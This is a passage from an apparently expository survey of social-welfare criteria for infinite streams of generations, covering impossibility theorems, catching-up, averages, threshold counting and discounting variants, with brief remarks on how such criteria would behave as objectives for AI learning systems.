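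In 1970 the logician Robert Solovay built a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. The model satisfies the usual axioms, except that the axiom of choice is replaced by dependent choice, a weaker axiom that permits endless sequences of choices, each depending on the one before. Zame remarks that these axioms suffice for almost all of economics and classical analysis. Since no order of Svensson's kind exists in Solovay's model, nobody can prove from these axioms that one exists.

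The full axiom of choice guarantees that the order exists but does not describe it. Zame also proved that no one can define a ranking by a formula and then prove that it is complete and transitive and satisfies both conditions.

Lauwers reached his result through a different irregular object, a non-Ramsey collection. Dubey and colleagues define it as a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets inside the collection and some outside it. Any order with finite anonymity and strong Pareto yields such a collection. Lauwers needed only a Pareto condition for gains to infinitely many generations, and Greinecker and Nielsen note that Ram Sewak Dubey proved a version for weak Pareto in 2011. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020) adds that the reverse derivations fail, so the existence of these orders requires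 strictly more of the axiom of choice than the existence of non-measurable or non-Ramsey sets.

One of Zame's theorems is wrong. It implied that any complete order satisfying both conditions must rank almost all pairs of streams as equally good. In a forthcoming correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen present a counterexample, an order that satisfies both conditions and ranks one stream strictly above the other in almost all pairs. The faulty step is valid if the order is measurable. Zame's later proofs assume measurability in order to derive a contradiction, so the results on non-measurability and definability stand, and nobody can find out how such an order ranks the streams.

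### What a system could compute

No real-valued function represents the lexicographic order either, but a program can apply it by reading both streams until they differ. No program can apply an order that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto. If a program always stopped with the right verdict whenever one stream was better than the other, each verdict would depend on finitely many entries. The event "x ranks above y" would then have a well-defined probability, which Zame's proof shows is impossible.

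The obstacle is anonymity, not fairness in general. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) gives an explicit complete order that satisfies strong Pareto and favours the worse off. If two streams differ for only two generations, and the same one is worse off in both, the stream that is better for that generation ranks higher. The order exists whenever every set of possible welfare levels has a lowest member, as with whole-number grades from 0 to 100. To compare two streams, start with the lowest grade and find the first generation that has that grade in one stream but not in the other. The stream that gives that generation the higher grade ranks higher. If there is no such generation, repeat the test with the next grade up. Because the test checks generations in order of date, it ranks (1, 0, 1, 1, …) above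 (0, 1, 1, 1, …), which finite anonymity forbids.

A real system doesn't have to rank all streams, because it can only consider plans that have a finite description. All such plans fit in a single list, so the procedure behind Szpilrajn's lemma can settle the pairs one after another, without the axiom of choice. A function can even represent the resulting order. Basu and Mitra's impossibility proof doesn't rule this out, because it requires more streams than any list contains.

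This avoids the theorems, but it is unattractive because the ranking of two open plans would depend on the order of the list and on arbitrary decisions about earlier pairs. Two systems built on the same ethical conditions could therefore give opposite advice. There is also no general method for determining whether one plan, described by a program, ever leaves a generation worse off than another plan does, because that could require checking every date. A system that leaves some pairs unranked avoids the arbitrary decisions, but it needs another way to choose when it meets such a pair.

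### Stationarity and the alternating streams

So far the conditions have concerned a single ranking at a single date. Stationarity brings in the passage of time, and it conflicts with equal treatment in a way that doesn't involve completeness or functions. Asheim and colleagues report a theorem by Bhaskar Dutta from 2008 about two alternating streams:

a = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)

b = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)

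Putting a 1 in front of b gives a, and putting a 0 in front of a gives b. If a ranking satisfies strong Pareto and stationarity and can compare the two at all, it must rank a above b:

1. Suppose instead that b is at least as good as a.
2. Put a 1 in front of both. By stationarity, (1, b) is at least as good as (1, a).
3. But (1, b) is a, while (1, a) is better than (0, a) by strong Pareto, and (0, a) is b.
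4. So a is better than b, which contradicts the first line.

The two streams contain the same good and bad periods, and swapping each odd-numbered generation in a with the next one gives b. Finite anonymity doesn't require ranking them equally, because infinitely many generations move. But a ranks higher only because its good periods come one place earlier. Anyone who thinks the two streams are equally good has to reject strong Pareto or stationarity.

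### Proposition 2: stationarity against finite anonymity

No welfare function satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, so isolating the effect of stationarity requires a weaker sensitivity condition. Asheim and colleagues use restricted dominance, under which lowering the first generation's welfare makes a constant stream worse. They also assume that the welfare function W is monotone, meaning that raising welfare levels never lowers a stream's value.

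Their continuity condition, limited discontinuity, is very mild and concerns only the constant streams (c, c, c, …). As c rises from 0 to 1, the value of the stream may jump many times, but there must be at least one interval of c, however short, with no jump. They prove in Proposition 2 that no monotone social welfare function satisfies limited discontinuity, restricted dominance, stationarity and finite anonymity.

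For the proof, choose two levels in the range without jumps, say 0.4 and 0.6. The stream (0.4, 0.6, 0.6, …) is worse than 0.6 forever, by restricted dominance, and at least as good as 0.4 forever, because W is monotone. Without jumps, there must be a level between them that is exactly as good if everyone has it. Suppose that it is 0.5. Then:

1. (0.4, 0.6, 0.6, …) is as good as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …).
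2. Put 0.5 in front of both. By stationarity, (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, …) is as good as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …).
3. Swap the first two levels. By finite anonymity, (0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, …) is also as good as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …), and therefore as good as (0.4, 0.6, 0.6, …).
4. Remove the 0.4 from both. By stationarity, (0.5, 0.6, 0.6, …) is as good as (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, …).

The last line contradicts restricted dominance. Any other level below 0.6 in place of 0.5 leads to the same contradiction.

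Without stationarity, the other conditions are compatible, since maximin satisfies all of them. Maximin scores a stream by its lowest level, or by the level that its worst-off generations approach if there is no lowest. It rates (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, …) and (0.2, 0.9, 0.9, …) as equally good, but once the first generation is gone, it ranks 0.9 forever above 0.5 forever, so it isn't stationary. A planner who wanted time consistency would have to keep counting the 0.2 after it had passed. As Asheim and colleagues point out, every future that stays above 0.2 would then be equally good, so the rule couldn't help the planner choose among them. By the result about the three conditions on time, every rule that isn't stationary must violate either time consistency or time invariance, though few lose as much as maximin does here.

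Giving up restricted dominance also removes the conflict. A rule that scores streams only by their welfare in the distant future can satisfy finite anonymity and stationarity, but then nothing that happens to the first million generations makes any difference. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) construct functions that avoid Proposition 2 by restricting the welfare levels that a generation can have.

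One can also rank welfare streams without a numerical welfare function. Asheim and colleagues mention versions of the undiscounted sum and of leximin that apply to endless streams and satisfy finite anonymity, strong Pareto and stationarity together. These rankings leave many pairs of streams unranked, and completing them again requires non-constructive mathematics.

The table assumes that welfare can take any value from 0 to 1. "Not constructible" means that the axiom of choice implies a complete order exists, but nobody can describe one explicitly.

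| Conditions | Kind of ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong anonymity, strong Pareto | Any, even incomplete | Impossible |
| Finite anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity | Complete order | Impossible (Diamond) |
| Finite anonymity, strong Pareto | Function | Impossible, even with two welfare levels (Basu and Mitra) |
| Finite anonymity, strong Pareto | Complete order | Possible (Svensson), but not constructible |
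| Finite anonymity, weak Pareto | Function | Impossible |
| Finite anonymity, weak Pareto | Complete order | Possible, but not constructible |
| Finite anonymity, strong Pareto, stationarity | Incomplete ranking | Possible (undiscounted sum, leximin) |
| Finite anonymity, strong Pareto, stationarity | Complete order | Possible, but not constructible |
| Finite anonymity, restricted dominance, limited discontinuity, stationarity | Monotone function | Impossible (Proposition 2) |
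| Finite anonymity, restricted dominance, limited discontinuity | Monotone function | Possible (maximin) |
| Strong Pareto, continuity, stationarity | Function | Possible (discounted sum) |

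## Equal weight by partial rankings, averages and counts

A planner can weight every generation equally by giving up something else. The planner can leave some pairs of welfare streams unranked, or compare long-run averages, which stay the same if welfare changes for only a finite number of generations. Counting badly-off generations gives a complete ranking that can respond to a change in a single generation, but tiny changes in welfare can make a stream's value jump.

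### Comparing running totals

Two plans can't be ranked by total welfare when both totals are infinite. In 1965 the economists Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker each proposed comparing the plans' running totals of welfare at each date.

Under the catching-up criterion, x is at least as good as y if, from some date onwards, x's running total is never below y's. The stricter overtaking criterion ranks x above y only if, from some date onwards, x's total is always higher, and ranks them equally only if, from some date onwards, the totals are always the same.

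In the forest example, the steady plan's total passes the felling plan's at the ninth generation and keeps growing, so both criteria rank the steady plan higher. They also rank 0.3 forever above 0.25 forever. Both satisfy finite anonymity, because finitely many swaps don't change any total after the last generation they move. They satisfy strong Pareto too, because a gain for one generation raises every total from then on.

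The two criteria differ on the alternating streams a = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and b = (0, 1, 0, 1, …):

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total of a | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Running total of b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The total of a is never below that of b and repeatedly exceeds it, so catching-up ranks a above b. Overtaking leaves them unranked because a is neither always ahead nor always level. Both criteria satisfy strong Pareto and stationarity, and by Dutta's theorem any ranking that satisfies these conditions must rank a above b if it compares them at all.

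Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, also discusses a fixed-step version of catching-up, which compares totals only at regular intervals. If the totals are compared at every second date, a and b are always level, so this version ranks them equally. But it violates stationarity, because putting a 1 in front of both streams changes the ranking. Stream a becomes (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) and b becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …), so a is ahead at every second date.

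Catching-up leaves two streams unranked when the lead in cumulative welfare keeps switching between them. For example, (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, …) is ahead of (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, …) after one generation, behind after three, ahead again after five, and so on forever.

### Rankings that don't depend on dates

Running totals depend on the order in which generations live. Goodman and Lederman (2024) argue in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* that this fits badly with Ramsey's view that a person's place in time is irrelevant. If a single generation can contain infinitely many people, there is no natural order in which to add up their welfare.

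Permutation invariance requires that rearranging two streams, x and y, in the same way never changes how they rank. Strong anonymity requires a rearranged stream to be as good as the original, which conflicts with strong Pareto. Permutation invariance avoids this conflict because if someone is better off in x than in y and nobody is worse off, that remains true after we rearrange both streams together.

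But permutation invariance rules out both catching-up and overtaking. Suppose that two generations in every three are well off in x, and the remaining one is well off in y:

x = (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …)

y = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, …)

The running total of x is always higher, so both criteria rank x above y. But infinitely many generations do better in x, and infinitely many do better in y. We can therefore pair each generation that does better in x with one that does better in y, and swapping the members of every pair turns x into y and y into x. If x ranked above y, then under permutation invariance y would also rank above x, so a permutation-invariant ranking can't place either above the other.

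x and y can't be equally good either. Let z be x with the first generation's welfare lowered from 1 to 0. By strong Pareto, z is worse than x, so if x and y were equally good, z would also be worse than y. But swapping the other generations in pairs as before, while leaving the first in place, turns z into y and y into z. By permutation invariance, y would then also be worse than z, which is a contradiction.

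So x and y must stay unranked, and no complete ranking satisfies both strong Pareto and permutation invariance. Goodman and Lederman credit this result to the philosopher Amanda Askell. The result is more severe than the corresponding one for finite anonymity, where the axiom of choice guarantees that a complete order exists.

Earlier work on partial rankings had mostly looked for the smallest ranking that meets a set of conditions, which leaves open whether a more decisive one exists. Goodman and Lederman look for the largest. Their candidate, the sum preorder, subtracts each generation's welfare in y from its welfare in x and adds up the differences. It places x at least as high as y if the sum is the same number, zero or more, in whatever order we add, or if it grows without limit in every order. For streams that each contain only finitely many different welfare levels, this amounts to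 three rules:

- If only finitely many generations fare differently in x and y, compare the totals for those generations.
- If infinitely many generations do better in x and only finitely many do better in y, x ranks higher.
- If infinitely many generations do better in x and infinitely many do better in y, the streams are unranked.

In the forest example, only the third and fourth generations do better under felling, so the steady plan ranks higher.

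When the only welfare levels are 0 and 1, the sum preorder is the largest ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and permutation invariance, meaning that whenever any such ranking places stream x at least as high as stream y, the sum preorder does too. With more levels, the theorem also requires quasi-independence, which means that if x is at least as good as y, this remains true after we mix both with any third stream, generation by generation and in the same proportions.

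Quasi-independence rules out a preference for equality. Finite anonymity makes (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5, …) and (0, 1, 0.5, 0.5, …) equally good. If we mix each half and half with (0, 1, 0.5, 0.5, …), we get (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …) and (0, 1, 0.5, 0.5, …), which quasi-independence then makes equally good too. Goodman and Lederman acknowledge this and treat quasi-independence as a starting point.

Without quasi-independence, a ranking can rank more pairs of options. Suppose that choosing x over y raises every odd-numbered generation from 0 to 1 and lowers every even-numbered one from 0.5 to 0. Each gain is twice as large as each loss. Goodman and Lederman construct a ranking that places x above y for this reason and still satisfies strong Pareto and permutation invariance. The sum preorder leaves the pair unranked, though a planner might well want a ranking.

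The sum preorder is also no longer the largest when a stream can contain infinitely many different levels. If infinitely many generations gain 1 while others lose 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the gains and losses both add up to infinity. The sum preorder then cannot rank the two streams, but a ranking that favours the gains can satisfy all the conditions. Whether a largest ranking exists in this setting is an open question.

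### Long-run averages

A stream's running average is its running total divided by the number of generations so far. If the running average approaches some number as the generations go by, that number is the stream's Cesàro average. The felling plan has a Cesàro average of 0, the steady plan has 0.25, and the alternating streams a and b both have 0.5.

When one stream has a higher average than another, its running total eventually stays ahead, so catching-up ranks them the same way. Catching-up also ranks many streams above others with the same average. The average has the advantage of giving each stream a number and being continuous.

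Nakamura proves that, among streams that have an average, ranking by the average is the only complete ranking that satisfies five conditions. Two are finite anonymity and continuity, which Diamond showed to be incompatible with strong Pareto. The other three are:

- Uniform Pareto: a stream is better if every generation gains by at least some fixed amount.
- One-generation additivity: adding the same amount to the same generation's welfare in two streams doesn't change how they rank.
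- Mean consistency: shorten each stream by keeping its first T generations and giving everyone later the average of those T. If the shortened x is at least as good as the shortened y for every T from some point on, then x is at least as good as y.

The proof begins with two streams that differ only in their first two generations, say (0.9, 0.1, …) and (0.6, 0.4, …). Adding 0.5 to the second generation in both gives (0.9, 0.6, …) and (0.6, 0.9, …), which are equally good by finite anonymity. By one-generation additivity, the original streams are equally good too. Moving welfare from one generation to another therefore makes no difference, whichever is better off.

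A series of such transfers can bring all of the first T generations to their average level, so each shortened stream is as good as a constant stream at that average. Uniform Pareto ranks constant streams by their level. Mean consistency extends the result to the full streams, and continuity makes streams with the same average equally good. A rule that scores streams by their lowest level also satisfies mean consistency, so that condition does not presuppose ranking by averages.

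Like quasi-independence, the transfers rule out a preference for equality. A planner who cares about equality would have to build that preference into the welfare numbers first, as the function u does in discounted utilitarianism.

Replacing strong Pareto with uniform Pareto has a larger drawback. Suppose that a thousand generations live at 0 and every later one lives at 1. The running average is 0.5 after 2,000 generations, 0.9 after 10,000 and 0.999 after a million, and it approaches 1. A stream with perfect welfare of 1 from the start also has an average of 1, so the two streams count as equally good. Nakamura notes that any stream whose welfare levels approach a limit has that limit as its average. The result would therefore be the same if the first million generations lived at 0.

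Even infinitely many generations can have no effect on the average if they are rare enough. If generations 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on have welfare 0 and all others have welfare 1, the average is still 1. Averaging also violates weak Pareto, since (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …) has the same average as a stream of zeros although every generation is better off in the first.

Discounting leads to the same place as γ approaches 1. Multiply a discounted sum by 1 − γ, so that a stream of constant welfare has its own level as its value. For any stream that has a Cesàro average, this value approaches the average as γ approaches 1, a result that goes back to the mathematician Georg Frobenius in 1880. With a thousand generations at 0 and everyone later at 1, the value is γ¹⁰⁰⁰:

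| γ | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the stream | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

A designer might raise the discount factor γ to be fairer to later generations. If a thousand wretched generations come before an endless good future, the good future hardly counts when γ is 0.99, and the wretched generations hardly count when it is 0.99999. Every γ below 1 gives the first generation some share of the total weight, but that share approaches zero as γ approaches 1.

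Average-reward reinforcement learning, which suits tasks with no natural end, has the agent maximise its long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. If each reward is the welfare of one generation, this is the Cesàro average. The agent would then have no reason to spare the thousand wretched generations if the long-run average were the same either way. A real training run has finitely many steps, so early rewards may affect what the agent learns, but the criterion gives them no weight.

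In some streams, the running average never settles. For example, if one generation has welfare 1, the next two have 0, the next four have 1, the next eight have 0, and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before, the running average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Nakamura shows that the same five conditions then allow many rankings, all of which must respect catching-up. One explicit function that meets the conditions gives this stream a value of 1/3 and another gives it 2/3, so the first ranks it below a constant stream of 0.5 and the second ranks it above.

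Nakamura also considers a stronger condition, under which adding the same stream to each of two others never changes their ranking. Functions with this property exist, but Nakamura's proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no explicit example.

### Counting generations below each threshold

Ranking by the average satisfies finite anonymity but not strong anonymity, since moving infinitely many generations can change an average. In October 2026 Dubey and colleagues published a social welfare function that satisfies strong anonymity, stationarity and restricted dominance together. It compares streams by counting badly-off generations:

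1. Put all the fractions between 0 and 1 in a fixed order. The paper's order begins 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 3/4, 1/4.
2. Use each fraction as a threshold, and count the generations whose welfare is below it. The count may be infinite.
3. Find the first threshold at which two streams have different counts. The stream with the smaller count ranks higher.

The table gives the first five counts for four streams.

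| Threshold | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felling plan | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Steady plan | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |
| Everyone at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |
| One generation at 0.49, all others at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The steady plan ranks above felling, but only the fifth threshold separates them.

This comparison works like the lexicographic order, but a real-valued function can represent it. A count can only be a whole number or infinity, so each possible count can have its own interval on the number line. Dubey and colleagues assign the interval from 1/4 to 3/8 to a count of zero, the interval from 7/16 to 15/32 to a count of one, and so on towards 1/2. An infinite count gets the interval from 3/4 to 7/8.

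The count at the first threshold selects one of these intervals. The count at the second threshold selects a smaller interval inside it, in the same proportions, and each later count narrows the range until a single number remains. Putting a minus sign in front of this number makes smaller counts better. Perfect welfare for everyone has the value −2/7, and zero welfare for everyone has the value −6/7.

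Strong anonymity holds because rearranging a stream doesn't change how many generations are below a threshold. Stationarity holds because putting the same welfare level in front of two streams doesn't change how they compare. At each threshold, both counts rise by one or neither does, and an infinite count stays infinite. Restricted dominance holds because there is always a fraction between two different welfare levels. For example, if every generation has welfare 0.6, lowering the first to 0.4 raises the count below 1/2 from zero to one, and no count falls.

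Asheim and colleagues conjectured that no monotone function could satisfy restricted dominance, stationarity and finite anonymity, even without limited discontinuity, the mild continuity condition in their Proposition 2. The counting function refutes the conjecture. To prove Proposition 2, they looked for a constant stream exactly as good as (0.4, 0.6, 0.6, …), but none exists under the counting function. That stream has one generation below 0.5. A constant stream is better if its level is at least 0.5, because it has no generations below 0.5, and worse if its level is lower, because it has infinitely many. The value of a constant stream therefore jumps as its level reaches 0.5. Dubey and colleagues show that a similar jump occurs at every fraction between 0 and 1.

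### What the counts get wrong

In the table above, the stream with every generation at 0.5 ranks above the stream with one generation at 0.49 and all others at 1, because the first threshold is 1/2 and only the second stream has a generation below it. Under this function, raising one generation by 0.01 therefore justifies lowering infinitely many others by half the scale.

If 2/3 came first in the order, the verdict would reverse, because infinitely many generations at 0.5 are below 2/3, compared with only one at 0.49. The proof works for any order of the fractions, so the conditions give no reason to choose one order over another.

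The function also ignores many gains. If everyone lives at 0 and one generation rises to 1, infinitely many generations remain below every threshold, so all the counts are still infinite. The same is true even if 99 in every 100 generations rise to 1. Dubey and colleagues prove that a gain for one generation counts whenever that generation started below the level that the worst-off generations approach in the improved stream. In these examples that level is 0, and no generation starts below it.

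The table shows how the criteria differ. "Neither" means that a criterion leaves the pair unranked.

| x | y | Catching-up | Overtaking | Sum preorder | Average | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | x | Neither | Neither | Equal | Equal |
| 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, … | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, … | x | x | Neither | x | Equal |
| Always 1 | A thousand generations at 0, then always 1 | x | x | x | Equal | x |
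| 1, then always 0 | Always 0 | x | x | x | Equal | Equal |
| Always 0.5 | One generation at 0.49, all others at 1 | y | y | y | y | x (with 1/2 first) |

In the last row, every criterion except the counting function gives the verdict most people would probably expect. The counting function is therefore more useful as a counterexample to the conjecture than as advice to a planner. It shows that equal treatment and stationarity are compatible with some sensitivity to a single generation, and that the continuity condition in Proposition 2 is essential.

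### Which welfare levels allow more sensitivity

The counting function doesn't satisfy weak Pareto. It ranks (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …) equal to a stream of zeros, even though every generation is better off in the first, because both streams have infinitely many generations below every positive threshold. No function with finite anonymity can satisfy weak Pareto if welfare can take any value from 0 to 1, but some can if welfare is restricted to a smaller set of levels.

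In their October 2026 paper, Dubey and Laguzzi use a condition they call almost weak Pareto. It ranks one stream above another if no generation is worse off and all but finitely many are better off. This is slightly stronger than weak Pareto because it still applies when a finite number of generations gain nothing.

They prove that a function can satisfy finite anonymity and almost weak Pareto if and only if the set of possible welfare levels contains no part ordered like the whole numbers, negative ones included. Such a part has no lowest and no highest member. An equivalent test is that every non-empty collection of levels must have a lowest member or a highest one. Some examples show where the line falls:

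| Possible welfare levels | Does such a function exist? |
|---|---|
| Whole-number grades from 0 to 100 | Yes |
| 1, 2, 3, … without limit | Yes |
| 0, 1/6, 1/4, … rising towards 1/2, and 1, 5/6, 3/4, … falling towards 1/2 | Yes |
| …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … | No |
| Every number from 0 to 1 | No |

There can therefore be infinitely many levels. They can cluster in the middle of the scale, but they cannot continue endlessly both downwards and upwards.

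For levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, Dubey and Laguzzi again construct the function by counting. The function first compares the number of generations at level 1, then the number at level 2, and so on, and fewer is always better. Levels above the first one shared by infinitely many generations don't matter.

To see why this satisfies almost weak Pareto, suppose that nobody is worse off in x than in y and that everyone after some date is better off. The later generations' welfare levels in x have a minimum, say 5, so only finitely many generations, all of them early, are below 5 in x. Each of these is also below 5 in y, and so is any later generation that is at exactly 5 in x. Fewer generations are therefore below 5 in x than in y, and x ranks higher by the counts. The argument fails when welfare can take any value from 0 to 1, because the later generations' levels may then have no minimum.

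The function also satisfies strong anonymity and stationarity, but it gives the worst-off extreme priority. It ranks an outcome with every generation at level 2 above an outcome with one generation at level 1 and all the others at level 100.

Dubey and the economist Tapan Mitra proved in 2011 that weak Pareto has the same dividing line between possible and impossible sets of levels, so moving to almost weak Pareto makes no further sets impossible. Dubey and Laguzzi also show that either someone can write down a function that satisfies both conditions, or every complete order that satisfies them is non-constructive.

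An AI system that records welfare in a fixed numerical format has only finitely many welfare levels, so a function that satisfies finite anonymity and a weak form of Pareto is possible. Basu and Mitra's theorem still rules out a function that satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto.

### Learning by small adjustments

None of these papers discusses machine learning, so what follows is inference. Many AI systems learn by changing their behaviour slightly and continuing in whatever direction improves their score. This works best when small improvements in behaviour produce small but noticeable improvements in the score.

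The threshold-counting function of Dubey and colleagues doesn't behave this way. With their intervals, raising everyone from 0.49 to 0.50 increases the value by at least 3/8, because the count at the first threshold falls from infinity to zero. Raising everyone from 0.40 to 0.45, an improvement five times as large, leaves the first ten counts unchanged and increases the value by less than a billionth. A learning system would get almost no signal from most improvements and a large one when everyone crossed an early threshold.

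Choosing different intervals would change the sizes of these steps but couldn't remove the jumps. By Proposition 2, any monotone function that satisfies restricted dominance, stationarity and finite anonymity must have jumps in every part of the scale, however small that part is.

The function also ignores some gains. If infinitely many generations live at 0, a system could rescue any finite number of them without changing its score, so nothing in training would encourage the rescue. The system couldn't learn from experience whether a count is infinite, because it observes only finitely many generations. It would need a model of the endless future, and an error about the far future could reverse its ranking of two plans.

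The average avoids the jumps, since raising everyone's welfare by 0.01 always raises the average by 0.01. But it gives a learning system no reason to help any finite group of generations, including everyone alive during the system's first thousand years.

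## Criteria that protect both the present and the far future

A long-run average gives no weight to the first thousand years, and a discounted sum can give almost none to anything after them. Economists have proposed several compromises. One rule takes a discounted sum of welfare and adds a weighted term for the level that welfare approaches in the long run. Rank-discounted utilitarianism gives the most weight to the worst-off generation instead of the earliest. Sustainable discounted utilitarianism discounts the future only when it is better off than the present.

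The theorems on discounting and equal weight imply a limit on any such rule. If a welfare function is continuous and monotone, satisfies restricted dominance, and is not a dictatorship of the present on converging streams, it can satisfy only one of strong Pareto, finite anonymity and stationarity. Each of the three rules satisfies a different one.

All of them build on the discounted sum, with γ and u as before and the weights rescaled to add up to 1:

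D(x) = (1 − γ)(u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …)

### A weight on the limit

Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, asked for a complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and is neither a dictatorship of the present nor a dictatorship of the future. In a dictatorship of the future, whenever one stream ranks above another, no change to the generations before some finite date can alter that order. Long-run averages fail this test. For streams whose welfare approaches a limit, a simple rule that passes both tests is

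C(x) = (1 − α)D(x) + α · lim u(xₜ)

where α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the limit. The discounted part responds to every generation, which secures strong Pareto. The limit keeps its full weight however far away it is.

Chichilnisky's main theorem describes all the rankings that meet these requirements and two more, continuity and independence. Independence means that the rate at which the ranking trades one generation's utility against another's does not depend on how much utility they have. Every such ranking is based on the sum of two parts. The first is a weighted sum of the generations' utilities, with positive weights that have a finite total but need not shrink at a constant rate. The second generalises the long-run average and does not change when the utilities of finitely many generations change.

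Streams such as (1, 0, 1, 0, …) have no limit. Chichilnisky covers them with the Hahn–Banach theorem, which guarantees that an extension of the limit to all bounded streams exists but gives no formula for it. A system could instead use the limit inferior, the level that the worst-off generations approach. This is easy to define but violates independence, because it scores (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) at 0 but their half-and-half mixture, 0.5 forever, at 0.5.

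In the forest example with γ at 0.7 and linear u, the felling plan has a discounted value of 0.301 and a limit of 0, while the steady plan scores 0.25 on both. Chichilnisky's rule favours the steady plan only if α is above about 0.17. The 1996 paper gives a similar example of a forest that dies out unless the economy restricts felling for an initial number of periods. For every discount factor, destroying the forest gives the higher discounted sum under some combination of waiting times, but a large enough weight on the long run preserves it. The extra weight makes no difference to the ranking if people live off a fixed stock of an exhaustible resource, because no positive level of consumption can last forever and the limit is zero under every plan.

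The rule also neglects the generations in between. Suppose that everyone has perfect welfare except generations 101 to 1,000,000, whose welfare is 0. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, this lowers the value of the stream by only about 0.00002, because discounting gives these generations almost no weight and the limit does not depend on them.

### Discounting by rank

Zuber and Asheim (2011), in *Justifying social discounting*, keep the shrinking weights but assign them by welfare instead of date. Let x₍₁₎ be the lowest welfare level in the stream, x₍₂₎ the next lowest, and so on. The value is

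R(x) = (1 − γ)(u(x₍₁₎) + γu(x₍₂₎) + γ²u(x₍₃₎) + …)

Some streams, such as (1, 0, 0, 0, …), have no such order, because infinitely many zeros would have to come before the 1. Asheim and colleagues give an equivalent definition that covers every stream, in which R(x) is the lowest value that the discounted sum can reach or approach when we rearrange the generations. If u(0) is 0, moving the 1 later brings the discounted sum of (1, 0, 0, 0, …) as close to 0 as we like, so R is 0.

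Because the definition already considers every rearrangement, the rule satisfies even strong anonymity. Zuber and Asheim derive it from that condition, together with completeness, continuity, monotonicity, restricted dominance and Koopmans's conditions of separability and stationarity. They impose Koopmans's conditions only on streams in which welfare never falls from one generation to the next. One of their examples shows why. With the levels divided by ten, one might accept that

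(0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, …) is better than (0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, …)

and still deny that

(0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, …) is better than (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, …).

Full separability would require the same answer to both comparisons. But the generation that gains 0.2 is one of the two worst off in the first comparison and becomes the best off in the second.

The discount factor now expresses a concern for equality. Even with linear u, moving welfare from a better-off generation to a worse-off one never lowers the value. The change also affects the rate for discounting goods, which under ordinary discounting is about ρ + θg. Under rank discounting it becomes about

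ρ × (rank gap ÷ time gap) + θg

where the rank gap is the number of places by which the later generation stands above the earlier one in the ordering from worst-off to best-off. If consumption rises steadily, the two gaps are equal and the usual formula returns. Suppose instead that consumption falls by 2 percent a period for a century and then jumps above its starting level for good. Between two generations in that century, with Nordhaus's values of 3 percent for ρ and 1 for θ, the ordinary formula still gives a positive rate of 1 percent. The rank formula gives minus 5 percent, so goods are worth more to the later, poorer generation.

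Zuber and Asheim apply this to the dispute over climate policy. If later generations will be richer despite climate change, a stronger concern for equality supports Nordhaus's gradual cuts in emissions over Stern's call for immediate action. If climate change will make them poorer, the same concern supports strong action now.

Strong anonymity has a price, and here even weak Pareto fails. Consider these two streams:

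x = (1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 4/5, …)

y = (1/4, 1/3, 1/5, 2/3, 1/6, 3/4, …)

Every generation is better off in x than in y, but both streams contain the same welfare levels in a different order, so the rule scores them equally. A generation's gain changes the score only if finitely many other generations are worse off than it. This is enough for the rule to satisfy strong Pareto among streams whose generations can be sorted from worst to best.

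A more practical difficulty is that the weights shrink quickly. With γ at 0.9, the hundred worst-off generations have more than 99.99 percent of the weight, whenever they live. The rule therefore ranks a stream in which every generation has welfare 0.01 above one in which a hundred generations have 0 and all others have 1. Raising γ reduces the problem, but for any γ below 1, a large enough finite group of the worst-off generations still has almost all the weight.

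### Discounting only a better-off future

Asheim and Mitra (2010), in *Sustainability and discounted utilitarianism in models of economic growth*, keep the order of dates but change what happens when the present is better off than the future. With x′ for the stream without its first generation, their rule satisfies

S(x) = the smaller of (1 − γ)u(x₁) + γS(x′) and S(x′)

If the first generation's welfare is lower than the value of what follows, the first expression is smaller and the rule discounts in the usual way. If it is higher, the second expression is smaller and the first generation's welfare doesn't count. We can calculate S by starting at some late date with the discounted value of everything from then on, and working backwards one generation at a time. The result approaches S(x) as that starting date moves further into the future.

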